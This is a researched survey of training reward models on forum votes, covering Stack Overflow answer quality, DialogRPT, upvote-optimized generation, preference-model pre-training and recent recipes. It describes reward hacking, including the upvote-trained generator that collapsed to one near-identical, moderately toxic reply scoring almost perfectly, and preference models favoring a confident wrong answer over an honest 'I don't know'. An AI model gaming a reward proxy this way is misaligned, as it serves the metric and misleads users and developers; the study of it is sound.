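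In the 2019 security study, 297 of the 536 accepted answers were secure (55.4%). Subtracting these from the study's totals leaves 488 secure answers among the 893 that askers did not accept (54.6%). Acceptance was therefore practically no help in predicting whether an answer was secure, and the answer's score was no better.

Acceptance may still show whether code solved the immediate problem. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers in that study had 32 copies of code for web connections, and askers accepted 13 (41%). The largest secure group had 65 copies of code for logging in to Facebook, and askers accepted 18 (28%). Most of the 65 were relevant but didn't fix the asker's problem. These are only two groups, but they suggest that askers reward a working solution even when it is unsafe.

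Anthropic's rule raises an accepted answer's score by a full level. This makes more sense for questions like "why do I get this error?", where the asker can see whether the fix worked, than for questions about the safest or most current method.

### How Stack Overflow changed the order

Until 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page, which gave accepted answers a large advantage. The default order now depends only on score. *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers* quotes the announcement, which said that users had asked for the change almost every year since 2013 and that research for a project on outdated answers had shown the company could go ahead.

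Other Stack Exchange sites can choose whether to pin accepted answers to the top. Ask Ubuntu decided to unpin them, while the video game site Arqade kept them pinned. In a dataset like SHP-2, which covers many sites and years, some accepted answers therefore received all their votes while pinned, others received only some of their votes while pinned, and newer ones may never have been pinned.

In 2022, Stack Overflow added an optional sort order called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight. A developer can do something similar with vote dates. Suppose each vote loses half its weight every year (an illustration, not Stack Overflow's formula). An answer with 100 votes from five years ago would score about 3, so it would rank below an answer with 10 votes from a year ago, which would score 5.

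Weighting votes this way helps with answers that go out of date, but it discards useful evidence where the facts don't change. A correct mathematical proof is still correct years after most of its readers voted. Recent votes are also fewer, so chance affects the result more. The half-life should therefore depend on the topic, and be much shorter for Node.js than for algebra.

### Experts and upvotes

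Fewer studies have checked Reddit answers against expert judgment. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. The experts compared answers from r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, including pairs in which one human answer had many upvotes and the other had fewer. The table shows how often they preferred the one with more upvotes. (The counts follow from the percentages and totals in the paper.)

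| Field | Experts | Pairs | Judgments for the answer with more upvotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Technology and computer science | 1 | 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| History | 3 | 5 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| All fields | 13 | 65 | 74 of 115 (64%) |

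Xu and colleagues report 62.4%, the average of the seven percentages. With only 65 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so votes probably do better than chance but may not do much better. The differences between fields could easily be random variation, since the law result, for example, depends on one expert and ten pairs. None of the fields is medicine.

Experts are not a perfect standard for correctness either. In fields with more than one expert, agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, where 1 is perfect. In 50 of the experts' explanations, all from comparisons between a human answer and one from a language model, factual accuracy was the most common topic, but how easy an answer was to follow decided the choice most often. An expert may therefore prefer a clear answer with a small mistake to a confusing one without any.

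An answer can also be better than another Reddit comment without being especially good. The same experts preferred an answer from a version of GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, to the highly upvoted human answer 61.8% of the time. History was the exception, where experts chose the human answer about three-quarters of the time.

Asking people to compare answers doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), most of the people who compared answers to r/explainlikeimfive questions were computer science graduate students. They said they often didn't know the topic well enough to judge whether an answer was correct, even with access to Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair, while the experts hired by Xu and colleagues reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. A paid worker with two minutes may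 be no better at spotting a false claim about blood clots than Reddit voters, some of whom may be doctors.

### Corrections in comments and edits

One defense of Stack Overflow is that its users correct errors even if the votes don't change. Someone points out the problem in a comment, and the author edits the answer or another user posts a better one. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* supports part of this. It found that most comments on answers are informative and that most are posted after the asker has accepted an answer.

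This process sometimes works. In 2011, an asker who wanted a simple way to encrypt text in Java accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure method. Several commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013. But many errors go uncorrected. Of the 32 insecure answers in the group about web connections, one included a warning, six had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had neither.

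In the sample of obsolete answers, 44.8% had a comment that supplied an updated solution. Someone reading the page can use these corrections, but a reward model can't learn from them if its training data contains only questions and answers.

The dataset includes edits, but readers may have voted on an earlier version of the text. If an author fixes a serious error after 40 people have voted, the score mostly reflects what readers thought of the version with the error. A corrected answer can therefore keep the early downvotes it received for that error.

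Developers could drop or recheck answers whose comments contain words such as "deprecated", "insecure" or "doesn't work". The keyword search by Zhang and colleagues was right about three times in four, which is good enough for choosing answers to recheck, but dropping every answer it flags would discard some good ones. It would also miss errors that nobody mentioned.

### When votes are good evidence

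Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem helps explain why votes track correctness well on some questions and badly on others. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently chooses between them. The table shows the chance that the correct answer wins.

| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 16% |

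A large number of votes is excellent evidence if voters are right slightly more than half the time. Below half, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a wide margin may only mean that many people share the same mistake. Real votes are also not independent, so 101 of them contain less information than the table implies.

What matters most, then, is whether an ordinary voter can tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

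| Kind of question | What a voter can usually judge | Best label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to fix an error message | Whether the fix works | A test if the code can run; otherwise votes and acceptance |
| How to encrypt data | Whether the code runs, but not whether it is safe | A security check or an expert |
| How to do something in a fast-changing library | Whether it worked at the time | A test on the current version, or recent votes |
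| Why something happens in the body | Whether the explanation is clear | An expert |
| Whether a proof is correct | Depends on the voter's training | A proof checker, if someone can write the proof in its language |
| Which of two correct explanations is easier to follow | Their own understanding | Votes |

Tests have an advantage over votes for judging code because the author's reputation and the answer's position on the page don't affect the result. But a test covers only what its author thought of. Code that turns off certificate validation would pass a test of whether the app connects, just as it satisfied many askers, so catching the problem takes a separate security check.

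Such checks can be automated. The 2017 security study trained a classifier on its reviewers' labels. In its best test round, the classifier flagged 65 of 84 insecure pieces of code and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. By contrast, neither score nor acceptance could separate secure code from insecure code in the later study.

Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof, are stricter still. They require proofs in a formal language, but people on Stack Exchange's mathematics site write mostly in ordinary prose and formulas. Someone has to translate the answer first, and if they misstate the theorem, the developer can end up with a valid proof of the wrong claim.

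Developers also want labels to capture more than correctness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* measured how well a model could predict people's preferences from automatic checks and written criteria, compared with a model trained on the texts themselves. Its software tasks include acceptance and votes on Stack Overflow. Predictions from the checks and criteria fell short of the text-trained model's by 8% to 28% on software tasks and by 8% to 26% on mathematics. Human annotators linked such gaps to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written.

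A developer can use the checks first and then the votes. If only one answer passes the checks, that result should decide the label, whatever the scores. If both pass, votes can help decide which one explains the solution better. If both fail, it is best to leave the pair out, because the scores would only teach the reward model which wrong answer people liked more.

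## Ranking dialogue replies by Reddit feedback, 2015 to 2022

Researchers were training models on Reddit votes several years before Stanford built SHP. From about 2015 to 2022, they tried to predict which comments would do well, then used such predictions to choose or write replies for chatbots. Their models were tiny by current standards, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what a new model could do. But the researchers ran into problems that still affect vote data, including one that appears only when a model trained on human comments judges machine-written text.

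### Predicting which comments would do well

In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) studied how much a comment's wording matters once topic and timing are controlled for. They trained a model to rank ten consecutive comments from the same thread by final score.

Even among ten consecutive comments, timing and thread structure helped a model find the top comment more than the text did. Averaged over six subreddits, random guessing was right 17.5% of the time (above 10% because of ties), and a model that used only timing and thread structure was right 24.9% of the time. Adding features such as wording, relevance and the author's reputation raised this to only 26.6%, and made the model worse in r/AskMen and r/worldnews.

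He, Ostendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Combinatorial Action Space*, used comment scores to reward a program that followed a discussion as it grew. Each time ten new comments appeared below the ones it was following, the program picked a few to follow next, and its reward was the sum of their final scores. A comment with a low score could still be a good choice if it led to popular replies.

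The program selected comments but did not write any. Picking three at a time on r/askscience, its best version averaged 711 points per discussion, compared with 656 for a simple linear model and 321 for random choices. A search that knew all the final scores averaged 2,109, so the program closed about a fifth of the gap between random choices and that search.

### How DialogRPT made its pairs

Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied this idea to chatbots in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020). Chatbots at the time learned to imitate likely replies and often produced bland ones. The team wanted a chatbot to generate several candidate replies and a second model to pick the one people would react to best. They called their set of ranking models DialogRPT.

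They decided against training on raw counts. A few threads collect most of the votes and replies, and a dull comment in a busy subreddit can outscore an interesting one in a quiet subreddit. Early comments also get more feedback, and visible scores sway voters. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on pairs that met four conditions:

1. Both replies answer the same post or comment, so the conversation above them is identical.
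2. People posted them no more than an hour apart.
3. The winner leads by a minimum margin. The team considered both the difference in counts and the difference in rank.
4. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can lose a pair but can't win one.

The second condition is a form of time matching, which is an advantage over SHP's timing rule in communities where later comments score higher. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news, and suggested that posts which stay on the front page for a day get several bursts of readers. In those communities, SHP's rule would favor comments that already had an advantage from their timing. The fourth condition also gives the model examples of replies that voters rejected, which SHP leaves out.

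Gao and colleagues trained a separate ranker for each of three kinds of feedback: the score, the number of direct replies, and the length of the longest chain of replies. The two reply measures had a rank correlation of 0.86 with each other, but only 0.35 and 0.33 with the score.

Training used the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model, so DialogRPT was a set of reward models in all but name.

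The paper reports training on 133 million pairs of human feedback, but this total seems to include about 46 million pairs that compare real replies with fake ones. There are about 88 million feedback pairs, of which 40.7 million are for votes. These pairs date from 2011 and 2012, and the test pairs date from 2013. Each ranker had 355 million parameters and used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Training started from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit conversations.

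### How well it predicted feedback

The table shows how often each method picked the reply with more feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Perplexity measures how unexpected a reply is to a language model, given the conversation. Reverse perplexity measures how unexpected the conversation is, given the reply, so it penalizes replies that could follow almost anything.

| Method | Votes | Direct replies | Length of the ensuing thread |
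| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 48.8% | 51.3% | 50.8% |
| Reverse perplexity | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Length of the reply | 53.1% | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| Average feedback for the words in the reply | 57.1% | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| DialogRPT | 68.3% | 75.2% | 69.5% |

Replies to which a chatbot assigned a higher probability (lower perplexity) were no more likely to be popular. DialogRPT predicted feedback much better than any of the simple methods. Votes were the hardest of the three kinds of feedback to predict, perhaps because a question invites replies, while no feature that simple identifies comments people will upvote.

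### Why it needed a human-like model

Every reply in the feedback pairs came from a person who had read the conversation, so nearly all were fluent and relevant. Because these qualities could rarely explain why one reply beat another, a ranker trained on the pairs would learn little about them, even though a chatbot's candidate replies may be irrelevant or make no sense.

Gao and colleagues handled this with a second kind of model, which estimates whether a reply is human-like. They trained one version to distinguish real replies from random comments elsewhere on Reddit, and another to distinguish them from both random comments and DialoGPT's output. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

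| What the model learned to predict | More upvoted reply over less upvoted | Real reply over a random comment | Human reply over DialoGPT's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | 68.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| Direct replies | 60.1% | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| Length of the ensuing thread | 58.8% | 51.2% | 64.7% |
| Human-like (random comments only) | 52.2% | 84.3% | 41.3% |
| Human-like (random comments and DialoGPT) | 52.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |

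The vote ranker could barely distinguish replies that belonged to the conversation from ones that did not. In the fourth row, a model trained only to reject irrelevant comments preferred DialoGPT's replies to real ones, presumably because they stuck closely to the topic. Fixing this required machine-generated replies in the training data. The same problem could affect any reward model trained only on human comments, including one trained on SHP alone, although a larger model may be better at recognizing relevance before it is trained on any pairs.

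To rank a chatbot's candidates, the team multiplied two estimates:

P(preferred and human-like) = P(preferred, if human-like) × P(human-like)

The first estimate came from converting h, the ranker's score for a reply, to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−h). This step is questionable because training on pairs fixes only the difference between two replies' scores, not their level. Suppose reply A has h = 1 and a 50% chance of being human-like, while reply B has h = 0 and a 70% chance. Multiplying each converted score by the chance of being human-like gives 0.37 for A and 0.35 for B, so A ranks higher. Adding 3 to both values of h would not change the training loss, but the products would become 0.49 and 0.67, and B would rank higher.

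### What human judges thought

Gao and colleagues tested the combination on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. For each pair, five people chose the reply they would rather send or receive. The next table shows how often each ranking method matched their choices.

| Ranking method | Agreement with the judges |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 53.9% |
| Reverse perplexity | 54.8% |
| All three feedback rankers, without the human-like model | 62.9% |
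| Human-like model and direct replies | 74.9% |
| Human-like model and votes | 76.0% |
| Human-like model and thread length | 76.2% |
| Human-like model and all three feedback rankers | 79.2% |

The paper concludes that votes match human preference best of the three kinds of feedback. The evidence is thin, since the three middle results are about a point apart, roughly the margin of error. The choice of feedback ranker made so little difference that the human-like model may account for most of the agreement with human preference. The paper doesn't report the result for the human-like model alone, which would show whether it does.

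DialogRPT's good result on DialoGPT's replies didn't carry over to later tests. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) included it among 23 automatic measures of dialogue quality and published code for running them. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) used that code on three sets of conversations that people had rated. DialogRPT's correlations with the ratings were −0.03, 0.03 and 0.12. Its correlations with the length of the reply were higher in all three sets, at 0.09, 0.36 and 0.27. These were conversations between two partners, on everyday topics or with assigned personas, so a model trained on Reddit threads from 2011 and 2012 may have learned little that applied to them.

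*Proto* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. The chatbot generated several candidate replies at each turn and used DialogRPT's human-like model to help choose among them, but did not use DialogRPT's vote or reply rankers.

### Writing text to win upvotes

A ranker can only choose from the replies it is given, but Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, used upvotes as the reward for a model that writes comments. "Offline" means that the model learned from a fixed set of 4 million Reddit comments and never posted its own to collect votes.

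Their method estimates how much each possible next token would raise the expected reward compared with the average choice. This is the token's advantage. When the model writes, it adjusts the usual probabilities:

new probability ∝ usual probability × e^(β × advantage)

The setting β controls how strongly the reward changes the model's token probabilities. Before rescaling, a token with an advantage of 0.1 becomes about 1.1 times as likely when β is 1 and about 25 times as likely when β is 32.

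Snell and colleagues gave a comment a reward of 10 if its vote count was positive and 0 if it was negative. They used only two values because typical counts differ so much between subreddits, but this meant that a comment with 2 upvotes received the same reward as one with 2,000. They acknowledged that other solutions were possible. Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016), in *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, had already found one that loses less information. They put comments with scores of 1 or less in the bottom level, split the rest at the median for that subreddit, and kept splitting the upper half until they had eight levels.

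Snell and colleagues trained one group of models on actual votes and another on the output of a vote predictor, a separate model that predicted whether a comment's vote count would be positive. They also used the predictor to score both groups. The table shows the models trained on actual votes. Entropy measures how varied a model's replies are, and a model that chooses evenly among n replies has an entropy of ln n.

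| Training | Average grade out of 10 | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating all comments | 4.87 | 127.65 |
| Imitating only comments with a positive count | 7.06 | 100.77 |
| Upvote reward, β = 1 | 6.29 | 39.11 |
| Upvote reward, β = 4 | 7.47 | 7.91 |
| Upvote reward, β = 8 | 9.05 | 1.55 |
| Upvote reward, β = 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 |

The model's grade became almost perfect, but its replies lost almost all their variety. Their entropy was 0.18, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely replies. Models trained on the predictor's output reached a perfect grade of 10, with an entropy below 1.

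Other results suggest that the grade meant little. A toxicity filter rated the replies from both groups at −5, its value for moderately toxic text, while replies from plain imitation averaged −3.51. The replies from the two groups varied so little that a single phrase could be responsible, so this isn't good evidence that upvotes favor toxicity. A model trained only to avoid toxic text, without any vote data, got a grade of 9.07, higher than the model that imitated upvoted comments. When a simpler learning method was used to optimize for the actual votes at high β, it also settled on virtually one reply, but the predictor gave that reply an average of 0.09.

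In early trials, human raters couldn't reliably judge whether a comment would get upvotes, so they couldn't check the predictor's output. Snell and colleagues attributed this to missing context, since many comments were as short as "Yes" or "Thank you", and to raters not knowing how Reddit users usually vote. The researchers treated the predictor as the best standard available, so the models trained on its output had no independent test.

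### Engagement and quality

Engagement is how much reaction a reply gets, while quality is how well it serves the person who receives it. Gao and colleagues' three targets show how easily the two can differ. Their paper gives scores for possible replies to someone who loves NLP (natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language). The ranker for thread length gave 0.70 to a reply asking how it works and 0.41 to one offering a free textbook, while the vote ranker gave the question 0.35 and the textbook 0.61.

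Votes are a closer measure of quality here, but still an imperfect one. Removing the placeholder for the textbook's web address lowered that reply's score only slightly. Gao and colleagues took this as a sign that the ranker wasn't simply detecting links. It also means the ranker scored the offer of a textbook almost as highly when the reader had no way to get it.

Replies are an even weaker sign. Fang and colleagues found that reply counts didn't reliably predict a comment's score, and they point out that some comments attract many replies because they are controversial. When Gao and colleagues fitted their three rankers to the human judgments, votes got a weight of 1.0 and thread length 0.48, but direct replies got −0.50. The judges seemed to dislike replies aimed at a crowd, which makes sense in a conversation between two people. The exact weights are uncertain, however, because thread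 length and direct replies overlap so much.

Chatbot studies that didn't use Reddit votes had similar results. In *Predictive Engagement* (2019), an engagement score alone correlated weakly with human judgments of 300 machine-written replies, and was useful mainly when combined with a relevance score. Users of the chatbot Proto gave longer conversations higher ratings up to a point, after which ratings fell, a decline Saha and colleagues attribute to repeated topics. Rewarding the bot for conversation length would have pushed conversations past that point.

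### What replaced this work

Gao and colleagues proposed using a ranker's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers later adopted that design, but mostly with other data. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI asked people to rank model-written replies and trained the reward model on their rankings. Such judges can mark down irrelevant or garbled replies, which removes the main reason for a separate model that scores how human-like a reply is. The goal also changed from building a chatbot that people enjoy chatting with to building an assistant that does what they ask. Votes still had a smaller role in training preference models. Anthropic had already used Reddit pairs in 2021 to prepare a preference model for training on elicited labels, and Stanford later built the SHP dataset from subreddits where people ask for help.

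## Vote data as preliminary or supplementary training for preference models

A developer who doesn't trust votes enough to train a preference model on them alone can train it on votes first and then correct it with elicited labels. Developers already train language models this way, first on a huge amount of general text and then on a small amount of carefully chosen text. In 2021, Askell and colleagues applied the idea to preference models and called the added stage preference model pre-training.

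### Anthropic's three stages

Their procedure was:

1. Train a language model on general text (400 billion tokens in their case).
2. Train it on millions of preference pairs from public websites.
3. Fine-tune it on a small set of labels for the task at hand, typically thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

The second stage was meant to reduce the number of expensive labels needed in the third. The public pairs came from three sources.

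| Source | What makes a text the better one | Training pairs | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | Votes and acceptance | 5.8 million | 70% |
| Reddit | Votes | 1.1 million | 13% |
| Wikipedia | An editor restored it after suspected vandalism | 1.4 million | 17% |

Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without the second stage. They then fine-tuned the models on summaries that paid workers had ranked, a common-sense test called HellaSwag, and five sets of ethics questions. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the second stage clearly improved average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less.

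These results support using votes for preliminary training when labels are scarce. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because only the summarization task involved people choosing between two responses, and none of the tasks was a conversation with an assistant. Each of the three sources helped when used alone, including Wikipedia, which has no votes. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to tell good text from bad in general, rather than from learning what voters liked.

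The second stage also needed an extra ingredient. Besides learning which text was better, the model had to learn to predict the better text word by word:

total loss = preference loss + language modeling loss on the better text

Without the second term, the votes helped when there were few labels, but with more labels the model did worse than one that skipped the stage. Training only to predict the better text worked about as well as skipping the stage. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on the preference loss alone learns shortcuts, such as the length of a text or how common its words are, and that also having to predict the text makes it learn something more substantial.

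### Good and bad instead of better and worse

Askell and colleagues also changed the form of the pairs, in a step they called binarization. If answer A beat answer B, they replaced that comparison with two others:

- GOOD:A beats BAD:A
- BAD:B beats GOOD:B

The two sides of each new comparison contain the same answer and differ only in the word in front of it. The model never has to compare A with B. It learns to judge whether each answer deserves the word "GOOD" or the word "BAD". In the Bradley-Terry formula, this becomes

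P(A is good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_GOOD:A − r_BAD:A))

where each r is the reward for the answer with that word in front. Training raises this probability for A and lowers the corresponding one for B.

Binarizing ranked pairs, which labels one answer in each pair good and the other bad, discards much of what the votes recorded. An answer with a score of 200 counts as bad if the other answer in its pair has 500, while an answer with a score of 1 counts as good if the other has 0. Yet accuracy after fine-tuning was higher with binarized pairs than with ordinary ranked pairs, by an average of 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

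The result surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a detailed order, which fine-tuning first has to undo if the later labels imply a different one. A model that has learned only a rough division into good and bad has less to undo.

They tested this explanation with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. They made four scrambled versions of the order by randomly swapping symbols, from 10 swaps in the first version to 640 in the last. They trained one model on pairs from each version, then fine-tuned it on pairs from the original order. The more scrambled the version a model had learned, the more fine-tuning data it needed, and with enough scrambling it did worse than a model with no earlier preference training. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one trained on a moderately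 scrambled order.

Binarization therefore helps if voters rank answers differently from the developer's labelers, but does some harm if they rank them similarly. It makes sense that it helped in these tests, since votes on programming answers have little to do with ethics questions. Labels for helpfulness might be closer to the votes, in which case ranked pairs could work better.

### Replacing the losing comment

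Askell and colleagues also tested Reddit pairs that included machine-written text. They trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the winning comments, then replaced every losing comment with one the model wrote.

Preference models trained on these pairs did much better on HellaSwag after fine-tuning and somewhat better on the summaries, but their results on ethics were mixed. The researchers suspected that the new pairs helped most where the fine-tuning data also contained machine-written text. All of HellaSwag's wrong answers are machine-written, so a model that has learned to recognize such text has an advantage there.

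That advantage is less useful for training a chatbot, because a language model writes all the candidate responses. The method also uses votes only to choose which human comments to imitate and keep, so it is closer to DialogRPT's human-like model than to a model of what voters prefer.

### The first assistants

Anthropic used the vote stage again for an early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It put all its preference models through this stage before fine-tuning them on about 160,000 choices made by workers, roughly one for every 50 public pairs. Because no model skipped the stage, we can't tell from the results how much it helped.

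One mistake is a sign that the models may have kept little from their training on votes. They strongly preferred a confident answer about US elections, which contained subtle errors, to an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer, and Bai and colleagues suggested that the models misjudged it because they had trained only on machine-written samples. But the models had also trained on millions of human-written posts in the vote stage, so this explanation works only if that training no longer had much effect.

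*Llama 2* (2023) describes a single mixture of open datasets, including vote data, and Meta's own labels for the chat models, with no separate stage of training on votes. Of the 2.9 million comparisons it lists, 1,038,480 come from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. These two sources make up 38% of the comparisons, and Meta's labels make up 49%.

Votes made up a smaller share of the actual training data. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness labels but only a sample of the open data. Meta's safety labels and Anthropic's data on harmful responses accounted for 90% of the safety model's training data, so votes made up less than 10%.

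At first, Meta needed the open data because its own labels were still arriving. It kept the data later because its experiments showed no sign that the data made the reward models worse, and because the variety might help them judge unfamiliar responses. That could make it harder for a language model to find responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. Meta presented this benefit of variety as a possibility rather than a measured result.

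Meta was much stricter about outside data when it fine-tuned the language model on example responses, where it set aside millions of examples from other sources, used 27,540 of its own, and got notably better results. A language model copies the style of its examples directly, while a preference pair affects it only through the reward model, which may be why lower-quality data did less damage in the pairs.

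Other developers in this period used one approach or the other. SHP supplied about a quarter of the 749,702 pairs in *UltraFeedback*'s mixture. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes preference model pre-training followed by fine-tuning. 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) also describes both stages, but the first uses public preference datasets. The company trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept only those that did well on its own benchmarks. The report doesn't mention forum votes at this stage.

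All these systems are now several generations old, and none of them shows what developers do today.

### Fifteen million pairs

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University ran the largest test of the vote stage, training models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They chose Stack Exchange after it did better than Reddit and Quora in a trial. They describe training the models to rank a higher-scoring answer above a lower-scoring one, without the words "GOOD" and "BAD" used in Anthropic's "binary" method. Their results therefore don't test binarization at this scale, although they call their method consistent with Anthropic's.

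Before any fine-tuning, the effect of more vote data depended on what the test measured. All three models got steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers. On questions with known answers, the largest model improved throughout, the middle one improved on some tests, and the smallest didn't improve on any. On tests of what people or GPT-4 preferred, more vote data didn't help at any size.

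Wang and colleagues think that style partly explains the last result. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same while accuracy on the second kept rising, so the model gradually relied less on length. Judges who like long answers would see this change as a decline. The pattern also fits Anthropic's suspicion that preference models learn shortcuts first, and suggests that enough data can gradually remove some of them.

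They then fine-tuned the two larger models on three sets of labels, with and without the vote stage. The table shows the average gain from the vote stage across the paper's 18 reward model tests, corrected for length and formatting.

| Labels for fine-tuning | Number of pairs | Gain for the 7-billion model | Gain for the 72-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
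| *UltraFeedback* | About 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| RLHFlow's mixture | About 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

As in Anthropic's experiments, votes helped most when there were few labels. With 800,000 labels, the 72-billion-parameter model did worse on seven of the 18 tests if it had been trained on votes first. The datasets differ in more than size. GPT-4, for instance, supplied the judgments in *UltraFeedback*, although Wang and colleagues call all three datasets human preference data.

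The gains were uneven across subjects. With the HelpSteer2 labels, the vote stage raised the 72-billion model's accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%, but its accuracy at predicting people's choices on Chatbot Arena only from 64.8% to 66.7%. (The paper's headline gains of 5% and 10% are relative, so they look larger than the differences in points.)

To find bad labels, the researchers also had another reward model judge the Stack Exchange pairs and removed those where it disagreed with the votes. This improved the results only slightly. They then trained models on just the removed pairs. These models were right about 37% to 38% of the time on Chatbot Arena choices and 16% to 20% on RewardBench. Guessing would give 50% on both. With the labels reversed, the removed pairs would have been about as useful as the ones they kept.

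Wang and colleagues argue that developers should keep such pairs because they reflect real human preferences, and removing them only copies the other reward model's preferences. This is plausible for questions of taste, but the models trained on the removed pairs were also right only about 35% to 36% of the time on tests with verified answers, which taste doesn't explain well. Stack Exchange votes seem to include a group of pairs that consistently rank the worse answer higher, but the rest of the data outweighs them.

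### Recipes since 2025

The same project is the clearest recent example of votes being used in a working training process. The Qwen team trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on the same internal labels, but only one model had already been trained on votes. The team then used each to train a version of the language model QwQ-32B. The version trained with the vote-trained preference model scored higher on all five internal tests. Coding rose from 56.6 to 64.5, instruction following from 61.2 to 66.2, and creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1, while mathematics rose by 2.3 points and open questions by 1.1.

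Other published recipes from 2025 rely on different data:

- NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 came from HelpSteer2 and its successor, and language models generated the rest, partly by having a strong model write deliberately bad responses. It lists no votes.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) built a set of 40 million pairs by combining human checks with judgments from language models. That is more than twice as many as the Qwen team got from Stack Exchange, so votes are no longer the only way to reach this scale.
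- *GRAM* (2025) kept a preliminary stage but removed the preferences from it. The model first learns to write two responses to a prompt, and only afterward learns which of two is better.
- *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains its reward model to tell the outputs of different language models apart, then fine-tunes it on 150,000 examples in which people ranked three responses.

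Large developers often keep their reward model data private, so votes may be more widely used than these recipes suggest. But interest in them may also decline. Wang and colleagues point out that programs can now check many answers in mathematics and coding directly, so developers depend less on reward models there. The vote stage helped their own reward models most in these subjects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses preference models mainly for open-ended tasks, where a program can't verify the response. For such tasks, Wang and colleagues expect better label collection to help more than additional pre-training data.

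In 2026, researchers still use SHP as a convenient dataset for comparing methods. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) tests on 1,000 SHP pairs alongside Anthropic's data, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses four SHP subreddits and scores the results with Stanford's SteamSHP. SteamSHP was trained on SHP's votes, so a high score means that a method produces responses that SteamSHP predicts Reddit voters would like.

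Naturally occurring preferences can also come from chatbot users. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on the feedback people gave during real conversations with language models, without any annotated pairs. These models matched or beat conventional reward models on several benchmarks. Unlike forum votes, such feedback is about machine-written responses and comes from the people who asked for them.

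## Reward models trained on votes compared with those trained on elicited labels

Some developers have trained reward models only or almost only on votes, without later correcting them with elicited labels. These models predict other votes fairly well. They are less reliable at predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would choose, and the results depend heavily on the forum and who wrote the answers.

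### SteamSHP

Stanford trained two reward models on SHP and called them SteamSHP. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, only slightly more than the 72.0% for the smaller model, which has 780 million.

SteamSHP takes a post and two responses, A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. RLHF needs a number for a single response, so a developer can leave B empty and use the probability of "A" as the reward. According to ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, a copy of the model's documentation, this probability is nearly always between 0.8 and 1, since almost any response is better than an empty one. Still, scoring two responses separately and choosing the one with the higher probability is only 0.6 points less accurate than showing the model both together.

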